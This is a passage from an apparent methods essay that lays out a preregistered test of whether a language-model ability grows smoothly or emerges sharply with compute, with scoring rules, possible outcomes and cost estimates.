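At 10¹⁹ operations, the strict score is about one success in 22,000 attempts, so the testers have to give the smallest models many attempts at each problem.

The negative logarithm of the strict score is 10, 6, 3.6 and 2.16, falling by 40% with each tenfold increase. The testers first rehearse by using the models up to 10²¹ to predict the score at 10²². If the prediction fails, they may change the method, but only before they register the forecast. Extending the pattern to 10²³ gives 1.30, or a strict score of 27%. The testers set a band of 21% to 33% to allow for errors in the fit and differences between runs.

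They then publish the problem generator, the marking program, a forecast of the final loss and these rules for five runs at 10²³ operations:

- The growth claim survives if the average strict score is at least 5 points higher than at 10²².
- The forecast survives if the average strict score lies between 21% and 33%.
- The sharp-rise claim survives if at least four of the five runs have a strict score above 60% and the average step score rises by more than 20 points, which is more than any earlier tenfold increase brought.
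- Each verdict must hold on at least three of the four tasks taken separately. Otherwise the testers report results for the tasks and make no claim about the ability.

| Result at 10²³ | Strict score | Step score | Growth claim | Forecast | Sharp-rise claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 12% | 70% | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Smooth growth | 27% | 81% | Survives | Survives | Refuted |
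| Sharp rise | 75% | 95% | Survives | Refuted | Survives |

If the ability does not grow even though the loss falls as predicted, the scaling hypothesis is false for this ability over this range of compute. This result would not refute the weak reading, but its supporters could no longer assume that a lower loss produces this ability. If the loss is outside its predicted band, the testers have to find out why before they draw any conclusion about the link between loss and ability.

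Smooth growth would refute the strong reading for this ability, because the ability would have appeared neither sharply nor unpredictably. Someone who saw only ordinary percentages from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ might still have called it emergent.

A sharp rise would be the best result for supporters of the strong reading, because their specific claim would have survived a test it could have failed. It would show that this method failed to predict the jump. To strengthen a broader claim of unpredictability, the testers could register forecasts from several methods, including fine-tuning. The fine-tuning forecast might well fail too, because the tenfold gap to the final model is more than twice the longest lead that Snell and colleagues achieved.

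If the five runs averaged 45% and all scored close to that, the ability would have grown faster than forecast but not sharply. If three runs scored 75% and two scored 12%, the average would be about 50%, though no run scored near it. Both the forecast and the sharp-rise claim would then fail under the rules, and the testers could register a new claim about the share of runs that learn the ability.

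### Cost and access

The five large runs use 5 × 10²³ operations in total, and the smaller ones about 0.7 × 10²³. The sum is a little under twice the compute used to train GPT-3. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and cost $2 an hour to rent. At those rates, the test takes about 400,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 1,000 chips, and costs about $800,000. Tuning the small models, paying staff and repeating failed runs would add to the cost.

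A large technology company could easily pay for the test. Most university groups would need a national supercomputer or a generous grant, but they could divide every level by ten and run the test for about $80,000. That version would test the same kinds of claims about weaker models, which might barely show an ability this demanding. Researchers with no training budget can use the method of Ruan and colleagues on public models if they register their formulas before the next models come out.

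Only the leading laboratories can run such a test at the frontier, and they train their largest models once, so they can't use a rule that requires four successful runs out of five. They can still register a predicted range for a single run. If that run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly as many as GPT-4's training, a series of small models with five seeds at each compute level, the largest using a thousandth of that compute, would add less than 1% to the total. For outsiders to trust the result, someone outside the laboratory would have to hold the test problems and a dated copy of the forecast, and be free to publish the result if the forecast fails.
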